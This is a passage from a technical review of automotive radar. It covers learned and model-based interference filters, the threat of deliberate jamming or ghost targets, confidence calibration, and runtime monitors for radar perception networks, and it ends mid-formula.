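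The best remedy in the simulation was to coordinate when and at which frequency each radar transmits, for example with satellite clocks. Separate frequency bands for different mounting positions helped less, and random delays between chirps hardly helped. Coordination requires carmakers to agree on a scheme. In *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for such an agreement by letting each radar learn from its own results which frequencies and start times work best, but they tested the idea only in simulation.

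When radars don't coordinate their transmissions, the receiver has to remove the interference. The simplest method, zeroing, deletes the disturbed samples. This removes little of the signal when the interference fills a tenth of the chirp, but nearly all of it when the interference fills nine tenths. Ramp filtering compares the same distance cell across successive chirps and suppresses values that stand out. In *Neurally Augmented Deep Unfolding for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, Overdevest, Koppelaar and colleagues consider simple methods still effective today but expect crowded frequencies to require more sophisticated ones. Pan and colleagues warn that filters in the receiver, including learned ones, work less well as the number of interferers grows, because the disturbances then overlap the echoes in both time and frequency.

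### What the first learned filters gained and lost

*A Deep Learning Approach for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2019) used simulated signals with one to four interferers to train a network that cleaned the signal before any Fourier transform. Rock and colleagues' best network worked on the finished range-Doppler map instead. They trained it on 2,000 simulated scenes and compared it with conventional methods on 250 others. The table gives the average ratio of object power to the remaining interference and noise, and the average error in the complex value (strength and phase) at the objects' peaks.

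| Signal | Object power over background | Error at object peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Noise but no interference | 46.2 dB | 1% |
| With interference, unfiltered | 26.7 dB | 10% |
| After zeroing | 40.4 dB | 8% |
| After zeroing and reconstruction | 43.2 dB | 3% |
| After ramp filtering | 46.5 dB | 15% |
| After the network | 98.8 dB | 78% |

The network's ratio is more than 50 decibels better than that of a signal that never had interference. Removing interference cannot explain such a gain. Rock and colleagues conclude that the network implicitly detects the objects and suppresses everything else. It therefore acts as a detector before the CFAR detector, with a threshold that no engineer chose. In some severely disturbed scenes, it failed to recognise real objects and suppressed them, and the CFAR detector cannot recover them.

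The 78 percent error matters for direction and classification, which depend on the phase and strength of the peaks. Rock and colleagues suggest using the filtered map only to find objects and taking the peak values from the unfiltered data. This keeps the network's distortions out of the later steps but leaves the interference in the peak values.

They tested their requirement that filtering create no ghost objects less rigorously than the noise suppression, because they looked for artefacts by eye. The power ratio is a poor substitute because it can stay high even when a ghost is present. If the network left a single ghost as strong as an average object in an otherwise empty background of 131,072 cells, the ratio would still be about 51 decibels, higher than the average for any conventional method in the table. Counting false detections after the CFAR step would test the requirement directly.

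Rock and colleagues also trained networks on scenes with at most two interferers and tested them with three. The ratio dropped by 5.6 decibels for a network with 160 weights and by 23.9 decibels for one with about 10,000. Both still suppressed noise better than the conventional methods, but the larger network had adapted more closely to its training data.

Researchers next used real echoes. *Deep Interference Mitigation and Denoising of Real-World FMCW Radar Signals* (2020) describes networks trained on radar measurements with simulated interference added. This mixture became the usual test material in Graz, because a network needs the same scene with and without interference, and recording many such pairs on the road is very laborious.

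*Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (Rock, Roth and colleagues, 2022) compares simulated interference with one recorded disturbance. The two looked almost the same in the range-Doppler map, but the shape of the burst over time differed because the simulation left out the receiver's analogue filters, and perhaps also because of reflections. The similarity supports training on simulated interference, though one recording covers little of the variety of radars on the road.

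The 2022 work mainly aimed to fit a network into a radar sensor. A three-layer version had an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of 0.896 and needed 870 kilobytes of memory. Storing each number with 8 bits instead of 32 reduced the memory to 218 kilobytes and the score only to 0.894. With 4 bits the score fell to 0.862, and with 1 or 2 bits the network did worse than no filter. Nearly all the memory holds intermediate results, so compressing the weights alone would have saved little. Memory is no longer a strong argument against learned filters, but this result applies to interference like that used in training.

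### When the interference differs from the training data

When the REPAIR (Robust and Explainable AI for Radar Sensors) project with Infineon began, Franz Pernkopf, who led the work in Graz, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the successful tests had used interference similar to the training data. He said that until then even tiny changes in the measurements could make the output collapse. The project's final summary, published by FFG, also says that the prediction quality of earlier networks collapsed when the interference in a test differed from that in training.

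Oswald, Toth and colleagues (2023), in *Angle-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Interference Mitigation in Automotive Radar*, tested how well networks handle interference from directions missing from their training data. They added simulated interference to recordings from city streets, then trained one set of networks with interferers in all directions and another with interferers only at 45 degrees. They tested both sets with interferers in all directions. The older design in the comparison takes each antenna's map as a separate input with its own weights, so it can learn the phase pattern of one particular direction.

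The new design first applies a Fourier transform across the antennas, which gathers most of an interferer's energy into a few direction cells. It then slides the same small filter over distance, speed and direction. When the interferer changes direction, its pattern shifts to other cells but keeps nearly the same form, and the same filter processes it there. This property is called equivariance. The table gives the F1 scores, using the detections in the undisturbed recordings as the correct answers.

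| Filter | Number of weights | Trained on all directions | Trained only on 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older network | 23,152 | 0.835 | 0.535 |
| New network, smallest | 780 | 0.915 | 0.884 |
| New network, small | 2,760 | 0.946 | 0.913 |
| New network, medium | 10,176 | 0.960 | 0.890 |
| New network, large | 38,494 | 0.967 | 0.830 |
| Ramp filtering | None | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| No filter | None | 0.545 | 0.545 |

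After training on a single direction, the older network was slightly worse than no filter. The new design largely fixed this, but its largest version lost the most performance and ended up just below ramp filtering, which needs no training. Rock and colleagues had seen the same tendency with the number of interferers. In this experiment, the network with the highest score under familiar conditions was the new version that coped worst with a change.

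The remedy also covers only changes in direction. The team varied the direction but drew the interferers' sweep widths and durations from the same ranges in training and testing. No comparable symmetry relates a 5-microsecond burst to a 44-microsecond one. A formal robustness certificate would not help either, because it covers small changes to one recorded input, and a different interferer changes the whole map.

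The small network detected objects well but was less accurate than ramp filtering in phase, with a typical error of about 42 degrees at the objects' peaks, compared with 35 degrees. The effect on direction estimates depends on how much of the error all antennas share, which this measure does not capture. A later REPAIR paper, *Multiantenna Radar Signal Interference Mitigation Using Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), reports much better phase and direction estimates from networks that process the complex signals of several antennas together.

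### Training through the object detector

Most earlier filters learned to reproduce the clean signal as closely as possible. But a small error that is harmless when spread across the background can hide a pedestrian when it falls on the pedestrian's peak. In *End-to-End Training of Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation*, Oswald, Toth and colleagues (2023) therefore trained the filter on the detections that the CFAR detector makes from the filter's output.

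Training adjusts the weights by calculating how a slight change in each one would alter the error. A CFAR detector prevents this, because its answer jumps from "no object" to "object" at the threshold and does not change elsewhere. The team replaced the jump with a smooth curve during training:

*y* = 1/(1 + e^((β − *q*)/τ)).

The output *y* rises from 0 to 1 as *q*, the strength of a cell relative to its surroundings, passes the threshold β, and τ sets how gradual the rise is. Because most cells contain no object, a network could achieve a low error by reporting nothing. The team therefore gave errors on object cells three times the weight of errors on empty ones.

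The first three rows of the table show the same small network with different training goals. The error in signal strength is in arbitrary units, and lower is better.

| Training goal | Number of weights | F1 score | Error in signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the clean signal, including phase | 800 | 0.712 | 26,438 |
| Match only the clean signal's strength | 800 | 0.769 | 22,192 |
| Match the detections | 800 | 0.844 | 129,428 |
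| Match the detections, with separable filters | 632 | 0.921 | 148,641 |
| Zeroing, for comparison | None | 0.655 | 184,397 |

Separable filters process distance, speed and direction one after another, so a filter seven cells wide in each dimension needs 21 weights instead of 343. This saves computation, and it suits radar because an object's distance, speed and direction are nearly independent.

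Training on detections raised the F1 score from 0.712 to 0.844 but made the error in signal strength almost five times as large. The filtered map is therefore better for finding objects but worse for identifying them by echo strength. The network is also tuned to one CFAR detector, so if an update changes the detector's threshold, the carmaker needs to retest the filter and perhaps retrain it.

These scores cannot be compared with those in the previous table, because this test also checks the direction of each detection. A detection counts as correct if it lies within three distance cells, three speed cells and one direction cell of the true one. The correct answers again come from a CFAR detector run on the undisturbed recordings, so a filter gets no credit for an object that this detector missed.

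### Removing an interfering chirp without a network

REPAIR also produced a filter with no learned weights, which *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (Oswald and Pernkopf, 2025) describes. After mixing, an interfering burst is still a chirp, but with a different slope. On a plot of frequency against time, an object appears as a horizontal line and the burst as a sloping one. An ordinary Fourier transform in effect rotates this plot by 90 degrees, which squeezes each horizontal line into a single peak but leaves the burst spread out. The fractional Fourier transform can rotate the plot by any angle α, and at the right angle it squeezes the burst into a peak instead.

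In matrix form, the ordinary transform *W* can be split into eigenvectors *V* and eigenvalues Λ, and the fractional version raises the eigenvalues to a power:

*W*^(2α/π) = *V* Λ^(2α/π) *V*ᵀ.

At α = 90 degrees the power is 1, which gives the ordinary transform. At α = 0 the signal stays as it was.

The filter calculates the transform at 113 angles between −80 and 80 degrees and finds the strongest sample. If this sample is at least 20 decibels above the average power nearby, the filter treats it as interference and sets it and its close neighbours to zero. It repeats this until no remaining peak meets the threshold. The search leaves out angles near 90 degrees because real objects form peaks there.

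The filter loses at most 41 of the 896 samples in its extended signal to each burst, however long the burst lasts. For the 44-microsecond burst in the example, zeroing would have to delete more than nine tenths of the chirp. Zeroing also deletes different amounts from different chirps, which makes an object's signal strength fluctuate and produces false peaks along the speed axis, problems that the fractional method avoids.

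Oswald and Pernkopf tested the filter on 250 simulated recordings with one to three interferers. It outperformed zeroing, ramp filtering and another recent fractional method on all six measures, which include missed detections, false alarms and distortion of the peaks. Reducing the number of angles from 113 to 29 made little difference, so the filter does not need to match the burst's slope exactly.

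*On the Fractional Fourier Transform for FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation* (Oswald, Kulmer and Pernkopf, 2026) adapts the method to the cheaper receivers common in cars, which record only the real part of the signal. In these receivers, each interferer leaves two joined chirps that form a V. The new version can remove both chirps in one pass, and it again beat zeroing and ramp filtering on simulated data.

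They also applied the original form of the filter to a public recording of real interference and compared the result with the next frame, which was undisturbed. The filter recovered the hidden objects almost perfectly. This one disturbed frame is the only published evidence for the claim in FFG's summary that tests on public data confirmed reliable operation under real conditions. The test did not cover interference strong enough to overload the receiver, and the method does not yet account for interference that arrives along several paths.

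### Is a known signal model safer than a network?

Oswald and Pernkopf chose this approach because radar is critical to safety and, in their view, nobody has yet proven that neural networks remove interference robustly. The single-direction experiment supports their caution. Their method also makes errors easier to trace, because an engineer can link a missed burst to the threshold, the range of angles or the number of neighbouring samples removed.

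But a model-based filter also depends on the interference consisting of straight chirps. Some radars transmit phase-coded signals instead, and the fractional method has no matching angle for those. It can also miss a burst that is cut short because one of the two chirps ends, and removing one burst can damage another that crosses it. If the other radar's chirp slope nearly matches the radar's own, the burst resembles an object and the filter leaves it in place.

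Stevens, Overdevest and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models for Bayesian Inference on High-Rate Sensor Data*, make the general form of this reply. They argue that the assumed model of how a sensor produces its data rarely holds in practice, because of reflections and distortions in the sensor. They keep the part of the physics that is well known and learn the rest. Their model of the measurement is

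*y* = *Ax* + *n* + ε,

where *x* is the wanted signal, *A* describes the sensor, *n* is structured disturbance such as interference, and ε is ordinary receiver noise. One network learns what wanted signals look like and another what disturbances look like. The method then searches for a pair *x* and *n* that are both plausible and together explain the measurement. This check against the measurement makes it harder for the network to invent an object, though an unfamiliar disturbance can still end up in *x*. The calculation takes many steps, and Stevens and colleagues name speed as a main obstacle to using such methods in real time.

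The two approaches are likely to fail differently. If the fractional filter fails to detect a burst, it leaves the signal unchanged. A network alters every cell of the map even if it was not trained on that kind of interference, which is why the older network scored below the unfiltered signal. This favours the model-based filter as a default, at least where other cars use ordinary chirps, but it does not show which approach detects more objects. Oswald and Pernkopf left a comparison with networks to future work, and their simulated data differ from the city recordings used for the networks. A fair test would run both on the same recordings of real interference, including cases with phase-coded radars and overloaded receivers.

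### Deliberate deception

An attacker could cause the same kinds of interference deliberately. A strong disturbance hides weak objects, and a signal that resembles the radar's own echoes creates ghost objects. To hide objects, the attacker's signal must reach the radar's antenna with enough power in the right band. The earlier example suggests that an ordinary car radar could be powerful enough to hide a pedestrian at 100 m. Creating a believable ghost is harder, because the false signal has to fit the radar's chirps and stay consistent from frame to frame, or the tracker will discard the ghost.

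The filters described above offer little protection against such ghosts. The fractional method is designed to preserve signals that look like objects, and the networks learn to do the same. Rock, Oswald and their colleagues also drew the interferers' settings at random in their tests. This models traffic reasonably well, but an attacker can look for the settings that a filter handles worst. REPAIR's original plan listed targeted manipulation among the influences a radar must withstand, but FFG's final summary reports no result on it.

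An attacker might also target the network itself, making small changes to its input that are calculated to mislead it. In the fusion tests described earlier, where radar disturbances did little harm, Zhou, Wu and colleagues altered the radar points directly, which assumes access to the data inside the car. Someone at the roadside can only transmit a signal, which passes through the antennas, the mixing and the Fourier transforms before it reaches the network. The study therefore doesn't show which of these changes an outside attacker could produce.

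Defences against accidental interference may not work against an attacker. Pan and colleagues note that cooperative schemes need reliable communication and participation, which may be unavailable in a hostile setting. Their method assumes that every radar benefits from avoiding interference, but an attacker benefits from causing it. Random delays between chirps might be more useful against an attacker than in ordinary traffic, since they make the next chirp harder to predict. Longman and colleagues tested them only against accidental interference, where the radars' settings already varied at random.

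Requiring the camera to confirm each radar detection would expose many ghosts, but it would also make the system miss pedestrians in the dark. To measure this trade-off, a test team would have to place the transmitter outside the car, vary how much the attacker knows about the radar, and count both unnecessary braking events and missed objects.

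## Can a radar network tell when it is wrong?

If a car can detect that an output from its radar network is doubtful, it can give the camera more weight, keep a larger gap or slow down. Most networks that classify objects already attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each output, but tests on car radar show that this number often stays high when the scene is new to the network or the signal is disturbed. Researchers have therefore also built runtime monitors, which check separately during driving whether an input or output can be trusted.

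### Noise and missing knowledge

A network's answer can be uncertain because the data are noisy or because its training did not cover the case. The first kind is called aleatoric uncertainty. A distant pedestrian and a signpost may each leave a single weak peak in the radar map, and more training will not help to tell them apart if the echo does not contain the information. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training data would reduce it. A nearby electric scooter may return a strong, clear echo, but a network trained without scooters cannot classify it reliably.

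The distinction affects what the car should do. Halving the distance to the pedestrian makes the echo 16 times stronger, so another second of driving may resolve the network's uncertainty. The scooter, however, will still be unfamiliar to the network when the car gets closer.

An ordinary classifier does not separate the two. It calculates a score *z* for each class it knows and converts the scores to confidences with the softmax formula:

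*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

The network's confidences always add up to 1, so it has to divide that total among the known classes even if the object belongs to none of them. *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment* (Stelzer, Bartels and colleagues, 2026), a study of railway radar, adds that uncertainty estimates can themselves become less reliable when the data change.

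### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Calibration of confidence means agreement between the confidence a network states and how often it is right. It has nothing to do with calibrating the antennas. The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts *N* answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) · |accuracy − confidence|,

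where *n* is the number of answers in the group. Suppose a network gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.05. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.175. If the car braked for every object in the first group, its designers would expect one unnecessary braking in ten and get four.

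A low ECE does not make a network useful. With seven equally common classes, a network that always states a confidence of 1/7 is right one time in seven and has an ECE of zero. *RadProPoser* (2025), which estimates human poses by radar, similarly points out that error intervals for measured quantities can be perfectly calibrated but too wide to give much usable information.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes a version of the measure for object detectors that compares confidence with precision, the share of reported objects that are real. It does not count missed objects. A detector that finds only half of the pedestrians still gets a perfect score if it gives every report a confidence of 0.9 and nine out of ten reports are correct.

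### The Bosch experiments of 2021

The first study of this problem in automotive radar came from Bosch. For *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), Patel, Beluch and colleagues drove a test car with a radar on its front bumper past stationary objects of seven classes: car, construction barrier, motorbike, baby carriage, bicycle, pedestrian and stop sign. They recorded two scenes. The second differed from the first in its layout, driving patterns, pedestrians, and models of car, bicycle and motorbike.

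A network with three convolutional layers classified the region of the radar map around each object, up to 30 m away. The team trained it on 192,186 samples from the first scene. They tested it on 22,954 samples from a separate repetition of the drives through that scene and 33,895 samples from the second scene. The table gives averages over ten networks that started from different random weights.

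| Method | Familiar scene: accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | New scene: accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.7% | 0.117 | 0.82 | 59.4% | 0.307 | 0.85 |
| Temperature scaling | 81.7% | 0.064 | 0.70 | 59.4% | 0.224 | 0.74 |
| I-Max | 81.6% | 0.011 | 0.61 | 59.2% | 0.155 | 0.66 |
| Gaussian process | 81.7% | 0.019 | 0.59 | 59.4% | 0.134 | 0.62 |

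In the new scene, the original network was wrong four times in ten, and its confidence in those wrong answers was slightly higher than before. The plotted curves suggest that it was overconfident at every level. If so, its average confidence over all answers was about 0.90 (the accuracy of 0.594 plus the ECE of 0.307), which means its confidence averaged about 0.94 for right answers, compared with 0.85 for wrong ones. A confidence threshold is unlikely to separate right answers from wrong ones well when the gap is that small.

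The other three rows show recalibration, which corrects the confidences after training without changing the network's weights. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number *T* before the softmax. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the top class a confidence of 0.84, and *T* = 2 lowers this to 0.63. The scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. I-Max sorts the confidences into bins chosen to preserve as much information about the true class as possible. The last method fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve, but Patel and colleagues consider it too slow to use while driving.

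They fitted all three corrections to data from the familiar scene. I-Max removed nine tenths of the calibration error in that scene but only half in the new one. Even the best correction left a larger error in the new scene than the uncorrected network had in the familiar one. Recalibration therefore helps, but a carmaker that tests it only in familiar scenes will overestimate how much.

The team also disturbed the inputs artificially at three levels of severity. Accuracy fell to 75.9, 51.3 and 37.3 percent, but the network's confidence did not fall to match. Recalibration again reduced the calibration error but did not eliminate it. The disturbances only roughly resembled real ones, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such failures would happen on the road.

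Finally, the network had to classify five kinds of object it had not been trained on, including metal objects, sandbags and concrete blocks. None of its seven classes was correct, so the ideal output was a confidence of about 0.14 for each. The network still gave highly confident answers, but the Gaussian process lowered their confidence considerably.

### Training with softer labels

Part of the overconfidence comes from the labels. Training normally demands a confidence of 1 for the correct class, even when the echo is too weak to identify. In a sequel, Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra*, replaced each label *y* with a softer one:

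*ỹ* = (1 − ε)*y* + ε*v*.

Here *v* holds the overall share of each class, and ε sets how much of the label is spread over all classes. One version used a fixed ε of 0.1. Another increased ε with distance as ε = 1 − e^(−0.5*r*), where *r* rises from 0 for the nearest object to 1 for the farthest. For the farthest object, ε is 0.39, so if all seven classes are equally common, the label gives the correct class 0.66 instead of 1. A third version set ε from the average received power, which also accounts for objects that reflect weakly.

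The team tested the networks in two scenes not used in training. The objects were up to 43 m away instead of 30 m, so the original network's results differ from those above.

| Labels | First new scene: accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong | Second new scene: accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5% | 0.227 | 0.67 | 57.1% | 0.191 | 0.67 |
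| Softened equally | 53.1% | 0.108 | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.102 | 0.58 |
| Softened by distance | 53.2% | 0.048 | 0.49 | 57.8% | 0.033 | 0.48 |
| Softened by power | 53.5% | 0.036 | 0.45 | 57.4% | 0.033 | 0.47 |

The labels based on power cut the calibration error by more than 80 percent in both scenes, whereas recalibration had roughly halved it in a new scene. They also require no extra computation during driving. The network was still wrong more than 40 percent of the time, but its confidence now reflected that error rate.

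The gain probably comes mainly from better handling of noise. The method teaches the network to be less confident about weak and distant echoes, but it gives a nearby object with a strong echo nearly the same label as ordinary training would. A network trained this way could still be very confident about a concrete block ten metres ahead. The follow-up paper reports no test with unknown objects. When inputs were artificially disturbed, calibration error still grew as the disturbances became more severe, though it was lowest with the labels based on power.

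### Several networks or one

Disagreement between networks is a more direct measure of missing knowledge. In an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on inputs similar to the training data and disagree on others. A variant called dropout needs only one network, which it runs several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. *Bayesian Approximation-Based Trajectory Prediction and Tracking with 4D Radar* (2025) ran a car radar detector this way ten times per frame and compared the resulting boxes. Boxes that varied strongly were often false alarms. The repeated runs add computation to every frame, and if all ten miss a pedestrian, the method cannot reveal the error because there are no boxes to compare.

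Evidential learning needs only one run of the network, which outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible answers. Training encourages the network to keep this distribution wide when the evidence is weak. *Von Mises-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (Kulkarni and Reddy, 2026) compares this approach with an ensemble of three networks for finding the directions of one or two cars in a small section of the radar data, spanning about 6 m in range and 2 m/s in velocity.

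Each network in the ensemble describes a direction φ with a von Mises distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped around a circle:

*f*(φ) = e^(κ cos(φ − μ)) / (2π*I*₀(κ)).

The most likely direction is μ, and *I*₀ is a standard function that makes the total probability 1. The concentration κ is zero if every direction is equally likely and large if the peak is narrow. The average width of the three peaks measures noise, and the differences between their centres measure missing knowledge.

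On simulated data like that used in training, the ensemble placed 87 percent of single cars within 5 degrees of the true direction, compared with 68 percent for the evidential network. With two cars, the figures were 80 and 74 percent. The ensemble's uncertainty estimates were also smaller, but the values listed for them are inconsistent. For one pair of cars, the paper lists a κ of 56 and a standard deviation of 3.8 degrees, but its formulas give 7.7 degrees for that κ. All but one of the other listed values differ by the same factor of two. The inconsistency matters because the proposed tracker would use κ directly.

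Kulkarni and Reddy next replaced four or eight of the 16 antenna channels with noise and measured how well each method recognised the damaged inputs. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged input gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen undamaged one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Across the tests, the evidential network reached 0.974 to 0.991 and the ensemble 0.941 to 0.959.

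These figures do not show that either method would work as a monitor, because the warning score combines the estimated uncertainty with the distance between the estimated and true direction, and the true direction is unavailable on the road. The two methods should be compared again using the uncertainty alone, and on real recordings because all the data came from simulation.

### Unfamiliar and missing objects

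Other methods test directly whether an input resembles the training data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists debris, animals and unfamiliar vehicle types among the things a driving system may not be prepared for, and its examples are mostly from cameras. A common method records the network's internal activations during training, fits a bell curve to those of each class, and flags inputs whose activations lie far from every curve. Another method tries to reconstruct the input from what a network has learned and flags the parts it reconstructs badly.

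Some short-range radars that recognise people or their activities can also detect unfamiliar inputs. *FARE* (2025), for instance, combines this detection with face recognition. False alarms are harder to avoid on a road, which contains far more kinds of harmless variation than a room. In lidar data, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows earlier methods marking ordinary tree trunks in a forest as unfamiliar, an error that would make a car with such a monitor slow down on forest roads.

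A missed object may produce no detection, and therefore no confidence score to check. *TRIM* (2026), another lidar study, therefore monitors the detector's internal activations over time instead of the confidence of its detections. The same idea should apply to radar networks, but only if the object's echo leaves some trace inside the network. The monitor cannot detect the miss if a CFAR detector or an interference filter has already removed the echo.

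### Estimating the error rate without labels

A monitor can also assess many answers together. If the average confidence is 0.99, the simplest estimate is that 1 percent of the answers are wrong, but this fails when the network is confidently wrong. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the error rate as the optimal transport distance (the Wasserstein distance introduced earlier) between the network's outputs and the class frequencies in its training data.

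If there are only two classes, "object" and "empty", and 10 percent of the training cells contained an object, the method assigns the label "object" to the 10 percent of new cells with the highest object probability and "empty" to the others. It then averages the gap between each cell's probability and its assigned label.

The method works only if objects are about as common in use as in training. Zang and colleagues state this assumption and attribute the loss of performance to changes in clutter, but traffic density also changes constantly. The table shows the method applied to 1,000 cells, with a training share of 10 percent and a detector confidence of 0.99 for every cell.

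| Situation | Objects present | Objects reported | True error rate | Estimate from average confidence | Estimate from optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter hides half of the objects | 100 | 50 | 5% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Traffic halves, detector makes no mistakes | 50 | 50 | 0% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Traffic doubles, detector misses half | 200 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Traffic stays the same, 50 misses and 50 ghost objects | 100 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 1% |

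In the first row, 50 "object" labels must be assigned to cells that the detector scores as almost certainly empty. Each adds a gap of 0.99, and the estimate comes close to the truth. In the second row, the detector is perfect, but its outputs are identical, so the monitor raises a false alarm. In the third row, denser traffic hides the misses.

A proof in the paper gives the size of the effect. The distance between the reported class shares *q* and the training shares *p* is

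*d* = ½ Σ |*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ|,

and the estimate can never be lower than *d*/2. Halving the traffic makes *d* 5 percent, so even a perfect detector would get an estimated error rate of at least 2.5 percent. The last row shows a weakness that remains when traffic is constant. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not recognise errors that leave the class proportions unchanged.

They tested the method on data from a maritime radar on the coast at Yantai, China. The radar observed cargo ships and two steel buoys over three days in November 2022, and the dataset also contains a simulated target. The clutter changed from hour to hour with the sea conditions. The team trained eight detectors on one recording each and estimated their error rates on the other 70. They averaged the results so that severe failures counted as much as mild ones.

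With two classes, the estimate from average confidence was off by 32.2 percentage points and the transport estimate by 3.8. A refined version of the transport estimate, which counts only the gaps above a threshold, was off by 2.2 points. With five classes, the three estimates were off by 38.3, 9.5 and 6.2 points, respectively.

This is a large improvement on confidence, but the method suits the sea better than the road. Moored buoys stay in place, so the class frequencies probably stayed fairly constant. Cars also need a more precise estimate. If a pedestrian fills ten of the 131,072 cells in a range-Doppler map, missing that pedestrian changes the error rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, which is far too little to detect with an estimate that is off by two percentage points. A version for cars would have to count objects instead of cells and use separate reference frequencies for,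 say, motorways and city streets. A carmaker might then be able to use it to detect that the detectors in its fleet are getting worse, but not to identify which object a car has just missed.

### Checking a reported car against its echoes

*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) examines each reported car separately. A network first estimates the car's position, size and heading from a single frame. A physical model then calculates the echoes that such a car should produce, including which sides face the radar, how strongly each side reflects at that angle, and how many detections each 10 cm patch should give. The wheels should give extra detections because their parts move at different speeds, from zero to twice the speed of the car.

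The program rotates the predicted car from 10 degrees one way to 10 degrees the other, in 1-degree steps. At each of the 21 headings, it uses Wasserstein distance to compare the expected echoes with the measured ones, separately for the positions, number and strength of the detections. It scales each of the three distances from 0 for the best heading to 1 for the worst, adds them up, and selects the heading with the lowest sum.

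| Heading error on 1,192 frames | Network alone | After the physical check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5° | 2.8° |
| Frames with an error below 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames with an error of at least 5° | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Error exceeded in 5% of frames | 11.2° | 9.4° |

The reduction in large errors matters most for pre-crash restraints, which have to predict where the other car will hit. The check also works with any network that outputs a box, without retraining. But Engert and colleagues recorded a single test car in an indoor hall with a stationary radar, and they fitted the reflection values to that same car. The test set contains only around ten runs of about 120 frames each, so its frames are far from independent. A van, a wet road or a radar mounted on a moving car could change the result.

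The method also corrects every frame and never issues a warning. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true heading, it still rotated the car by an average of 3.35 degrees, almost as much as the network's mean error in the test. If the corrections follow a bell curve, a monitor that warned whenever the correction reached 5 degrees would therefore reject between a quarter and a third of correct headings. The final score is no better as an alarm, because the scaling is redone in every frame and one of the 21 headings can score well even when the reported car is a ghost object and none of them fits.

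In the railway study, Stelzer and colleagues use a similar comparison to produce a usable warning. They measure a train's speed with a radar that points at the track. One network estimates the speed from the received frequencies, and another predicts the frequencies that each possible speed should produce. If no speed matches the measurement well, the signal is probably disturbed. If another speed matches much better than the estimate, the estimate is probably wrong.

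When the team added a strong false peak to real measurements, the first network's speed estimate was off by an average of 12.5 m/s, while the best-matching speed was off by 0.46 m/s. On undisturbed data the first network was more accurate, with an error of 0.15 m/s compared with 0.34 m/s. The second network is therefore more useful as a check than as a replacement. All the disturbances were artificial, and a track bed's echo is much easier to predict than a street's.

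### What a monitor's mistakes cost

A monitor can itself be wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) treats its monitor as a form of fault tolerance during driving, but acknowledges that such classifiers are often less than 100 percent accurate. Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more errors, at the expense of more false alarms.

Suppose an hour of driving contains 360 separate scenes, as in the earlier calculation of test hours, and the network makes a serious error in one scene out of 100. Suppose also that the monitor has an AUROC of 0.97 and that its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the engineers accept false alarms in 5 percent of the correct scenes, the monitor catches about 85 percent of the errors, and the car gets about three justified warnings and 18 false ones every hour. If they raise the threshold to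 allow only one false alarm in ten hours, the monitor catches only 21 percent of the errors. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a monitor is good enough. Stelzer and colleagues likewise note that deciding when to reject a measurement requires more than this figure.

The benefit also depends on whether the network and the monitor fail together. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor independently overlooks one miss in ten, one pedestrian in 10,000 goes unnoticed. But Zang and colleagues point out that two detectors with the same design and training data may make the same mistake, in which case comparing them won't reveal it. A physical model or another type of sensor, such as a camera, is less likely to share the network's errors, although heavy wet snow can cover the radar and the camera at the same time.

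### What the car can do after a warning

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that lets a car continue in a reduced mode when perception becomes unreliable. One monitor compares several different perception systems by voting, and another looks for objects that may be missing from the training data. Voting among three systems can overrule the one that disagrees, but if there are only a radar and a camera, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong without showing which.

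The car's response should depend on how long the problem lasts. A dirty radar cover lasts long enough for the car to adapt once a monitor detects it. In the earlier rain example, the range for detecting a pedestrian fell from 100 m to 63 m. Driving about a fifth slower would reduce braking distance by the same proportion, to 63 percent of its former length, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The car could also switch off cruise control and tell the driver why.

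Doubt about a single object just ahead leaves no time for any of this. Emergency braking has to decide at once, and ignoring a doubtful detection is not automatically the safe choice. If *p* is the probability that the object is real, braking causes less expected harm when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*),

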